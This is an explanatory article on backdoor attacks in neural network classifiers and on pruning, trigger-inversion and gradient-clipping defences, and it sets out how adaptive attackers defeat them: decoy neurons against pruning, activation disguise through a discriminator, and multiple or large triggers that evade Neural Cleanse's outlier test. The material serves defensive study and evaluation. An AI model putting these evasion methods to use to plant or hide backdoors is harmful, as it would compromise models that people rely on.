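# Weight-based and gradient-based defences against backdoors in neural networks, and how they are tested against adaptive attackers

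## What a backdoor is and how a defence is scored

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An attacker plants it by tampering with the network's training examples or by altering the network itself. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it has a yellow note stuck on it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built such a classifier in *BadNets*, and much of the later research starts from their paper. Defences followed within a year, and Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers proposing them, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. Many of these defences work on the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, or on the gradients that training uses to set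 those numbers.

### How training plants a second rule

An image classifier computes a score for each class from an image's pixels and predicts the class with the highest score. The network classifies badly at first, and training adjusts its weights over many thousands of small steps. Each step runs a small batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the labels. It then uses the gradient of the loss to find the small change to the weights that would lower the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent.

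This procedure does not check whether a pattern is a sensible reason for a label. In the usual attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class, the target class. If a few hundred pictures of cats, trucks and frogs all carry a small white square and the label "bird", the easiest way to lower the loss on them is to treat the square as evidence of a bird. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out that the examples a network gets wrong have the most influence on gradient descent, so a few badly mislabelled images have a large effect on the network's weights. When they reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, about 75 poisoned images were enough, a poisoning rate (the share of training examples that the attacker has altered) of 0.15%.

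Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss on poisoned images during training, using a subtler attack they had designed. The loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high until the end of training when the trigger was removed. The network was classifying the poisoned images by the trigger and had hardly learned their content.

The network learns the ordinary rule from the untouched images. These don't contain the trigger, so the ordinary rule never conflicts with the backdoor rule, and the backdoor is hard to notice. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that their backdoored networks made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean images than an honestly trained network, and in some cases slightly fewer. A customer who checks the network on held-out images sees nothing wrong. In their road-sign network, however,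 they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Several families of defence start from that observation.

### The standard attacks

A handful of attacks recur in test after test. BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the image. Blended, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced, lays a second picture faintly over the whole of the first:

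$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $k$ is the overlay (a cartoon cat or random noise in the experiments) and $\alpha$ is the strength of the blend. The attacker keeps $\alpha$ small in the training data to escape notice and can raise it when using the backdoor. In a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000 images, 115 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work more than 80% of the time.

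*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a small, smooth distortion of the image as the trigger, so it adds no foreign content. When people were asked to tell altered images from genuine ones, the warped images fooled them 38.6% of the time, compared with at most 8.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every input. During training, some images carry a trigger made for another image and keep their true label, so the classifier learns to ignore mismatched triggers. On CIFAR-10, the matching trigger worked on 99.32% of images, while the classifier still correctly labelled 88.16% of images with a mismatched trigger.

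In all four attacks the poisoned images carry false labels, so anyone who looks through the data may notice a truck marked "bird". Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. Simply adding the trigger to these images works poorly, because a network can learn to recognise a bird from its ordinary features without relying on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. They then distorted each image slightly before adding the trigger, so that it was hard for a network to classify but still looked like a bird to a person. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half the classes. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and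 have a lower success rate.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Narcissus* that earlier clean-label attacks were weak because their triggers were unrelated to the target class. They used gradients on a substitute model to find a faint pattern that makes images look more strongly like the target class, and used that pattern as the trigger. The attacker needs examples of the target class and some loosely related pictures, but no other part of the victim's data. With 25 poisoned images out of 50,000 on CIFAR-10, Narcissus succeeded 97.36% of the time. At the same poisoning rate, BadNets succeeded 88.12% of the time with false labels and 2.60% with true ones. The Narcissus attacker also triples the strength of the pattern when using the backdoor, which helps the attack succeed.

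### Who attacks, and when a defender can act

These attacks assume attackers with different capabilities. A data-poisoning attacker can alter some training data and nothing else. Chen and colleagues studied a weak version, an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who can modify a whole dataset before releasing it but doesn't know what network the victim will train. A supply-chain attacker controls the training or edits the weights, then hands over a finished model. Gu and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker in the original BadNets setting, where a customer pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads one from a public repository. Their attacker may even set the weights by hand. *Plato's Form* (2026) considers the same kind of attacker for language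 models, in this case a malicious company offering fine-tuning.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts the standard attacks by whether the attacker needs only to poison the data or must also control training. BadNets, Blended and the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues need only poisoned data, whatever setting they were designed for. WaNet and Input-Aware, in their original form, need control of training. A defence that filters training data is therefore of no use to someone who has downloaded a model with a WaNet backdoor.

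A defender can step in before, during or after training.

| Point of defence | What the defender can see | What the defender can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training data, poisoned or not | The data, by removing or repairing suspicious examples, and the choice of network |
| During training | The data, the weights, and the loss and gradients at every step | The whole training procedure |
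| After training | The finished weights and usually a small clean set, but not the process that produced them | The weights, by pruning neurons or by further training |

The clean set in the last row is a small trusted sample of untampered data. Removing a backdoor by altering a trained model's weights is called purification, and most purification methods need such a sample. Wu and colleagues also count a stage in which the defender screens inputs while the model is in use, without changing its weights. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training, and about a third act during it.

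Even at the same stage, defenders differ in what they are assumed to have and know. In *Plato's Form*, the defender has only the finished weights of a language model, but may fine-tune them, use clean data and train further models for comparison. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) gives the defender no data, but the defender only has to determine whether the model has a backdoor and which class is the target. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), also on language models, assumes that the defender knows what sort of behaviour the attacker wanted, such as making the model comply with forbidden requests. A method that uses this knowledge should do better than one without it.

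### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe the outcome of a test. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, leaving out images that belong there anyway. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true class, $T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target class. Then

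$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(x) = y\big]$$

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big]$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, spread evenly over ten classes. For example, an attacker could poison 10% of the training set by adding the trigger to 5,000 images and labelling them all "bird". To measure the attack success rate (ASR), a tester sets aside the 1,000 test images of birds and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. If the model classifies 8,910 of these as birds, the ASR is 99%. If the defender then purifies the model and it classifies only 180 of the 9,000 as birds, the ASR falls to 2%.

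That result is better compared with the ASR of a clean model, which is slightly above zero because any classifier mistakes a few pictures for birds. Zeng and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.44% on a network that they had trained on clean data, which would be about 40 images in 9,000. The score also depends on excluding real birds. If the tester had kept them in, and the model had recognised all 1,000, the same purified model would have scored 1,180 out of 10,000, or 11.8%. Turner and colleagues include this exclusion in their definition, but the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), omits it. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same counting method.

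A low ASR is worthless if clean accuracy has collapsed. A model that answers "cat" to every picture has an ASR of zero, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%. Abad and colleagues tested a set of published defences on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and averaged the results over several attacks and network designs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a post-training defence called AIBD reduced the ASR to 0.0% but left a clean accuracy of 3.5%. BadExpert, another post-training defence, left a clean accuracy of 81.0% but an ASR of 66.8%. They ran every defence on its default settings, which they say probably understates how well several of them can work, but a defender facing an unknown attack would often have little basis for choosing better ones.

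Many defence papers don't report both numbers. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of those at AI conferences report ASR and 48% report clean accuracy, compared with 80% and 39% at security conferences. Some researchers add a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. It reveals when a defence has only changed the model's answer on triggered images from "bird" to another wrong class. Later benchmarks combine such measures into a single score.

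### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A defence that reduces one attack's ASR to 2% may do far worse against another attack. Researchers therefore distinguish fixed attacks, designed without regard to the defence being tested, from adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of that defence to defeat it.

The same attack can be adaptive against one defence and fixed against another. When Nguyen and Tran first trained networks on warped images, the networks learned tiny pixel-level artefacts of the warping, and Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, exposed them easily. Nguyen and Tran then changed the training so that images with other, random warps kept their true labels, which forced the network to learn the one chosen warp. The resulting attack, WaNet, is therefore adaptive against Neural Cleanse and fixed against every defence that came after it. Similarly, when a filter for high-frequency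 noise detected their Narcissus triggers, Zeng and colleagues restricted the trigger search to smooth, low-frequency patterns, and the filter no longer detected them reliably.

How far an attacker can adapt depends on what the attacker knows:

- **That a defence exists.** The attacker can take general precautions, such as poisoning fewer images or using a fainter trigger.
- **Which defence it is.** The attacker can go after the assumption on which it rests, for instance that one trigger works on every image.
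- **Its code.** The attacker can run the defence at home and keep revising the attack until the backdoor survives.
- **Its settings.** If the defender prunes a set number of neurons or raises an alarm above a set threshold, the attacker can aim to stay just out of reach.

A supply-chain attacker can do all this on the model the victim will receive, while a data-poisoning attacker has to work on a substitute and hope the result also holds for the victim's model.

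The US standards agency NIST (2025) says researchers should test defences against strong adaptive attacks as well as familiar ones. Its advice concerns evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates the input to a model whose training was not tampered with. Defences against evasion have long been passing weak tests and then failing against stronger attacks, and researchers defeated 13 of them in one study. About 58% of the backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed came with any test or discussion of an adaptive attacker, even counting attackers who made only a modest effort.

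## The first repairs, 2018 to 2020: pruning, fine-tuning and trigger inversion

Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their road-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Removing such neurons should disable the backdoor, and a defender can look for them without knowing the trigger, since they stay inactive on ordinary images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) built a repair on this idea.

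### Pruning the quiet neurons

The defender in their paper faces a supply-chain attacker, who has to return a network of the agreed design. The defender holds a clean set that the attacker has never seen, and prunes the network in three steps:

1. Run the clean set through the network and record the average activation (the size of the output) of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
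3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

Liu and colleagues tried this on three backdoored networks. The first recognised faces, with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. The second recognised spoken digits, and a burst of noise made it output the next digit up. The third classified road signs, and a sticky note made it give a wrong answer, which could be any other class. Because any wrong answer counted, they measured attack success on the road signs as the proportion of the network's accuracy lost to the trigger. This makes the defender's job harder than with a single target class.

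Pruning first removed neurons that were idle on all inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, and attack success collapsed while clean accuracy held steady. This happened once 68% to 82% of the layer was gone, depending on the network. Finally, pruning began to remove neurons that ordinary inputs needed. A defender without the trigger can't measure attack success and must decide when to stop from clean accuracy alone. Stopping after clean accuracy had dropped by about 4% cut attack success from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on road signs.

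### The pruning-aware attack and the case for fine-tuning

The same paper contains an adaptive attack on this defence. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its quiet neurons, and then trains what remains on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the ordinary task. If the smaller network can't learn both, the attacker puts a neuron back and tries again. Finally, the attacker restores all the pruned neurons as decoys, lowering their biases (the constants added to their inputs) so that they stay quiet on clean images. The defender's pruning then removes these neurons first and leaves the backdoor in place.

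On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning affected the backdoor. On the speech network, pruning enough to lower attack success to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. The attack violated the assumption that a backdoor relies on neurons that clean inputs don't activate.

Liu and colleagues responded with fine-pruning, which follows pruning with fine-tuning, a short further round of training on the clean set. Fine-tuning alone often fails against the ordinary attack because the backdoor's neurons output zero on clean images, so their gradients are also zero and training doesn't change their weights. Pruning removes those neurons. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only the decoys, but the backdoor sits in neurons that clean images activate, so fine-tuning can change them. The table gives attack success in per cent.

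| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Road signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Road signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and fine-tuning finished within minutes on the hardware used. The paper also models attack and defence as a game in which the defender's payoff is clean accuracy minus attack success. On speech, the payoff for fine-pruning was 0.968 against the ordinary attack and 0.986 against the pruning-aware one, compared with 0.555 and 0.468 for fine-tuning alone. Fine-pruning is therefore the better of the two defences against either attack.

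That game leaves out an attacker who designs against both steps of fine-pruning, since the pruning-aware attack targets only the pruning step. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out an attacker supplying weights from which fine-tuning settles on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise amounts to training from scratch, but did not establish how much a defender would need.

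### Neural Cleanse: recovering the trigger

Fine-pruning is applied to every model and doesn't reveal whether the model had a backdoor. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a way to detect a backdoor and recover an approximate version of its trigger. They reasoned that a backdoor reduces how much an image must be changed to be classified as the attacker's target. Getting a clean network to classify an arbitrary picture as a bird takes large changes, but if a backdoored network classifies any picture with a small white square as a bird, the change needed is no bigger than the square.

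The method searches for the smallest such change, one class at a time. It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the colours, and a mask $m$, which sets for each pixel how far the pattern replaces the image, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For each class $t$, gradient descent adjusts the mask and pattern, with the network's weights held fixed, to solve

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(t,\; f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

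Here $X$ is the defender's set of clean images, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is low when the network assigns the altered images to class $t$. The term $\lVert m\rVert_1$ adds up the mask's values to measure the trigger's size. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much size counts, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images. This kind of search is called trigger inversion.

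The result is one mask size per class, and an outlier test picks out any that are suspiciously small. The test takes the median size, then the median distance of all the sizes from that median (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). The anomaly index of a class with mask size $s$ is

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A class counts as backdoored if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

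In an invented example, a CIFAR-10 classifier has these mask sizes: airplane 63, automobile 56, bird 14, cat 48, deer 58, dog 51, frog 60, horse 66, ship 71 and truck 53. The median is 57. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 9, 9, 14 and 43, so the MAD is 6 and the denominator is about 8.9. Bird has an index of 43 / 8.9, or 4.8, and the test flags it. Cat, the next smallest, has an index of 1.0.

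An attacker can evade the test in two ways, which the same invented numbers illustrate. The first is to use a bigger trigger. If the mask for bird grows to 42, its index is 1.7 and the model passes. The second is to plant backdoors for five classes at once. Suppose automobile, bird, cat, dog and truck have masks of 12, 14, 13, 15 and 16, and the other five are unchanged. Half the masks are now small, so the median falls to 37, the MAD rises to 23.5, and no class has an index above 1.

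Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They built four with the BadNets method and took two from other researchers, who had designed the triggers to strongly activate chosen neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. The test sometimes flagged the wrong classes as well. In one face recognition network covering 1,283 people, it flagged the true target and 23 others. Searching all the classes of that network took 5.2 hours, but dropping unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

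### Unlearning the recovered trigger

The defender can also use the recovered trigger to repair the network. The defender takes a tenth of the original training data, adds the trigger to a fifth of those images while keeping their true labels, and trains the network on the mixture for one pass. This trains the network to ignore the trigger when classifying images. It reduced attack success to 6.7% or less on all six networks and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

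One pass of training on the same images without the trigger left attack success above 93% on all four BadNets networks. One of these was a face recogniser with the same design and face dataset as the one from which Liu and colleagues had completely removed a backdoor by fine-tuning alone. The triggers differed, however, and Liu and colleagues trained until the network stopped improving. How well fine-tuning works evidently depends a good deal on such details.

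Wang and colleagues also used the recovered trigger to guide pruning, removing first the neurons whose activation changed most when the trigger appeared. On a road-sign network, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced attack success to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. The method worked poorly on one of the borrowed networks, where the recovered trigger was less than a tenth the size of the real one and sat elsewhere in the image. Pruning 30% of the neurons there reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought it had mostly worked.

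They measured several limits of their method. On road signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the outlier test missed square triggers larger than 14 by 14, and it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. The search still recovered the triggers when the number of backdoored classes made the test unreliable, so a defender could skip the test and unlearn a trigger for every class. When nine triggers led to the same class, each run found only one of them, but three rounds of search and repair brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%. A backdoor that works only on images from certain classes requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes.

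### Training a model to look normal

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, targeted an assumption shared by many early defences: that clean and triggered images produce different activations inside the network. Under this assumption, a picture of a truck with a white square may get the label "bird", but its activations in the later layers should still differ from those of real birds.

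Their attacker controls training and adds a second network, a discriminator, which looks at the activations in one layer and guesses whether the image had a trigger. The two networks train against each other. The classifier minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)), B(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the attacker's labels $y$, $H(x)$ stands for the activations, $D$ is the discriminator, $B(x)$ is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's loss. Because of the minus sign, the classifier gains whenever the discriminator guesses badly. By the end, clean and triggered images produce nearly the same activations.

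They tested this on two defences that filter the training data and then retrain. Spectral signatures discards the images whose activations lie furthest along the direction in which a class varies most. Activation clustering splits the images in each class into two groups by their activations and discards the suspicious group. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, an ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 1.5% after spectral signatures and retraining, while the disguised one had an ASR of 97.3%. After activation clustering and retraining, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%. The disguised backdoor's ASR stayed at or above 74% across both defences, two datasets and two network designs.

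These results hold only if the attacker supplies the network that the defender uses for filtering. A defender who has the poisoned data can instead train a new network on it and examine that network's activations, which would not carry the attacker's disguise.

The pruning step of Neural Cleanse works on the finished model, so it has no such protection. Tan and Shokri gave it the true trigger, in effect assuming a perfect search, and did not test the search or the outlier test. Against the disguised VGG network, pruning removed the backdoor only after clean accuracy had dropped to 20%. They also built an attack for this defence alone, which breaks its assumption that important backdoor neurons change their activation a lot. The attack finds the neurons that pruning would remove and retrains the network to shrink their activations by a factor of 100,000 or more while keeping its classifications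 the same. The activations of the backdoor's neurons then differ only slightly between clean and triggered images, so the defender prunes useful neurons instead. Tan and Shokri left out of this comparison two of the four combinations of dataset and network, where pruning had already failed against the ordinary backdoor.

### Failure without a clever attacker

The next re-examination was *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* by Veldanda and Garg (2020), from the group that developed fine-pruning. They tested published defences against nine backdoors, most of which were no more elaborate than those in the original papers, and counted a defence as successful if it brought the ASR below 20%. Fine-pruning succeeded against one of the nine backdoors and Neural Cleanse against three. The table shows the results for six of the backdoors, in per cent. An asterisk marks cases where they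 gave Neural Cleanse the target class.

| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern on digits, labels left true | 100 | 14.7 | 4.8* |
| Sticky note on road signs | 99.8 | 99.7 | 12.4 |
| Colour filter over road signs | 90.1 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Sunglasses on faces | 100 | 96.0 | 38.1* |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8* |
| Pattern that turns each digit into the next | 95.9 | 57.4 | Failed to run |

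The sunglasses result is the most damaging to fine-pruning, which had reduced attack success to zero on the same kind of backdoor in 2018. Veldanda and Garg changed only ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each step in gradient descent). With the new settings, the backdoor's neurons also responded to clean faces. The assumption that these neurons stay inactive on clean inputs had held for one way of training a network, and an attacker could violate it unintentionally.

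It also weakens the argument for the fine-tuning step. Liu and colleagues expected that once clean images activate the backdoor's neurons, fine-tuning would change those neurons and remove the backdoor. Here clean images did activate them, but the backdoor survived. Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't directly penalise the backdoor, because those images never conflict with the backdoor rule.

Neural Cleanse's search is biased towards small, compact changes, but sunglasses cover a large area of a face, and the triggers it recovered for them had the wrong size, shape and colour. The triangle and square activate the backdoor only when both are present, and they can be placed apart from each other. Neural Cleanse also assumes a single target class with a shortcut from all the others. The last row has no such class, because the new label depends on the original digit.

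### The same defences in recent tests

Fine-pruning is still the third most common baseline in the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, and none of the five most common baselines is newer than 2021. A new defence can therefore look strong by beating methods that already fail on well-known attacks.

How often fine-pruning fails is clear from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with twelve published attacks, mostly at a poisoning rate of 5%, and gave fine-pruning a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. Seven of the twelve backdoors kept an ASR above 70%, and the other five fell below 20%. For six attacks described earlier, the ASR in per cent was:

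| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 43.96 | 71.71 |
| Blended | 100 | 99.61 | 99.99 |
| WaNet | 99.37 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| Input-Aware | 97.10 | 2.16 | 1.22 |
| Label-Consistent | 100 | 88.52 | 93.57 |
| Narcissus | 99.64 | 92.91 | 96.54 |

The attacks hardest for a person to see were among the easiest to remove. WaNet's warping is far less visible than the cartoon cat of Blended, yet fine-pruning nearly eliminated WaNet and hardly affected Blended. Xu and colleagues suggest that an attack which changes the pixels only slightly has to produce a stronger response inside the network to succeed, and this makes its neurons stand out. They attribute fine-pruning's poor results to the way it ranks neurons, which is designed for shrinking a network and doesn't look for signs of a backdoor. Later pruning methods that do look for such signs did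 much better on Blended, and one cut its ASR to 0.33%.

Fine-tuning alone, with a fifth as much clean data, usually reduced clean accuracy more than fine-pruning did. But it left a lower ASR on nine of the twelve attacks, so the 2018 advice to always prefer fine-pruning doesn't hold here.

Neural Cleanse still detects the kind of backdoor its inventors designed it to find. Abad and colleagues ran it and two newer detectors on ten poisoned models per setting. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks across different network designs, as well as AdvDoor, whose trigger is a pattern found by gradient search. They missed every successful Narcissus attack. Neural Cleanse also did badly against Grond, which Xu and colleagues designed to spread a backdoor thinly over many neurons. Out of 20 Grond models at each poisoning rate, it flagged five at 5%, two at 1% and one at 0.5%.

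## Changing how the model is trained, from 2018

Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse both start from a network that has already learned the backdoor. Someone who trains a network on untrusted data can instead try to stop the backdoor from forming. This defence applies to data-poisoning attackers, because a supply-chain attacker runs the training and would leave the defence out. The defender sees every example but doesn't know which ones, if any, the attacker has altered. Some methods therefore limit how much the network can learn from any single example. Others look for poisoned examples by measuring how quickly the network learns them.

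### Limiting what one example can teach

The best-known way to limit the influence of single examples comes from privacy research. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed a training procedure called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), so that a finished network would reveal little about any one record in its training data. Each step works as follows:

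1. Pick a random group of $L$ examples and compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each one.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$ without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and divide by $L$.
4. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

In symbols,

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert_2 / C\right)}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

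where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise relative to the limit $C$.

Suppose a batch has 199 clean images with gradients of length 1 and one poisoned image with a gradient of length 20. In ordinary training, the poisoned image can move the weights as far as 20 clean images that all push in the same direction. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of $C = 1$ means the poisoned image can move them no further than one clean image can. Each gradient has to be clipped separately before the batch is averaged, because otherwise the poisoned gradient will already have shifted the average.

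Abadi and colleagues proved that the procedure satisfies differential privacy. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $d$ and $d'$ be two datasets that differ in a single example. Then for any set $S$ of possible finished networks,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S] + \delta$$

When the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ is small, any one example hardly affects the network that training produces. The small number $\delta$ allows for a slight chance that the bound fails.

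Differential privacy limits the effect of poisoning, but this protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) explains that an attacker with $k$ poisoned examples cannot reduce the expected loss on the attacker's own goal below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value without poison. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this limit is 0.7% of the starting value for five poisoned examples. It is practically zero for 75, the number that Turner and colleagues needed for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. Certified training aims to derive stronger guarantees from bounds like this one, but only experiments can show whether DP-SGD stops a realistic backdoor.

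### Clipping and noise against real backdoors

Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, reported very favourable results from an early experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They reversed four pixels in the corner of some images and labelled each altered image as the next digit up. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, for a clipping limit of 1.

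| Poisoning rate | Ordinary training | Clipping alone | Clipping with a little noise ($\sigma = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.93 / 47.85 | 97.66 / 0.23 | 97.55 / 0.25 |
| 1% | 98.95 / 97.12 | 97.84 / 0.35 | 97.70 / 0.28 |
| 5% | 99.11 / 98.10 | 97.46 / 0.30 | 97.34 / 0.39 |

Clipping alone stopped the backdoor, and adding noise gave no further protection. Without noise the procedure gives no privacy guarantee, so the protection came from the cap on each gradient and not from differential privacy. Accuracy fell by a small amount, but this at least doubled the share of clean digits that the network got wrong. Each pass over the training data also took up to 80 times as long on the hardware used.

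The clipped network could also be used to find the poisoned images. Because it had not learned the backdoor, those images kept a high loss, so sorting the training images from highest to lowest loss put them near the top. Clipping raised the score for this ranking, where 100 is perfect, from 27 to 92 at a poisoning rate of 1%, and from 15 to 95 at 5%.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, examined why capping gradients should work. Using small grey pictures of clothing, they compared poisoned and clean gradients by the ratio of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In one test they laid coats over dresses and kept the label "dress". These images conflict with the clean data, and throughout training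 their gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed against them.

The backdoor behaved differently. Hong and colleagues put a white square on a set of images 1% the size of the training set, labelled them all "coat", and continued training a network that had already learned from clean data. At first the poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones. The difference then faded, and by the end of 20 passes both the length ratio and the cosine were close to zero. The network had learned the square with little conflict with what it had learned before. A defence that relies on oversized gradients therefore has to act before the backdoor has formed.

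Hong and colleagues use the term gradient shaping for any defence that evens out these differences in length and direction, with DP-SGD as their example. They tested DP-SGD against other kinds of poisoning, not backdoors, but one result is directly relevant to backdoors. In that test, the attacker wanted the network to misclassify one chosen shopping record. When the attacker could add several poisoned records, the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time against clipping alone, although the average number of records needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Clipping limits the length of each gradient, but several clipped gradients that point the same way still add up. Adding a large amount of noise cut the success rate to 7%, but it also reduced the network's accuracy by three quarters.

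Clipping alone worked for Du and colleagues against about 3,000 poisoned digits, although by this reasoning it should fail against a backdoor attacker, who usually has hundreds of examples that share a trigger. It may have worked because their attack relabelled each digit as the next one up, so the poisoned gradients pushed towards ten different labels and partly cancelled out. This cancellation would not occur in an attack with a single target class.

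Razmi and colleagues tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, using a small patch that made the network mistake one class for another. They trained only the last layers, on top of a network pretrained on a large set of photographs. Ordinary training gave 91.24% clean accuracy and an ASR of 98.1% when they poisoned half of the source class. With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ and at most a tenth of the source class (500 images) poisoned, DP-SGD stopped the attack completely, but accuracy fell by about 10%. With well-chosen settings and $\varepsilon = 2$, accuracy was 88.67% and the ASR was no more than 1%. Poisoning more images raised the ASR again.

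The result also depended on the clipping limit, the noise, the learning rate and the variant of gradient descent. In some cases a tighter clipping limit made the backdoor stronger. Razmi and colleagues suspect that with heavy noise, tight clipping and a low learning rate, the network could hardly learn what ordinary pictures look like but still learned the trigger, which is the same in every poisoned image. They think differences in these settings explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether DP-SGD works as a defence. As with fine-pruning, the defender cannot tune these settings by measuring the ASR.

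PATE, another privacy method, did better in their tests. It trains many networks, here 200, on separate slices of the data and has them vote on labels for training a final network. Few of the 200 networks get enough poisoned data to learn the trigger. Training the final network only on images where a large majority of them agree removes most of the poisoned images. The protection comes from splitting the data. The noise that PATE adds for privacy mainly lowered accuracy, and the method did best without it.

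### The accuracy that this costs

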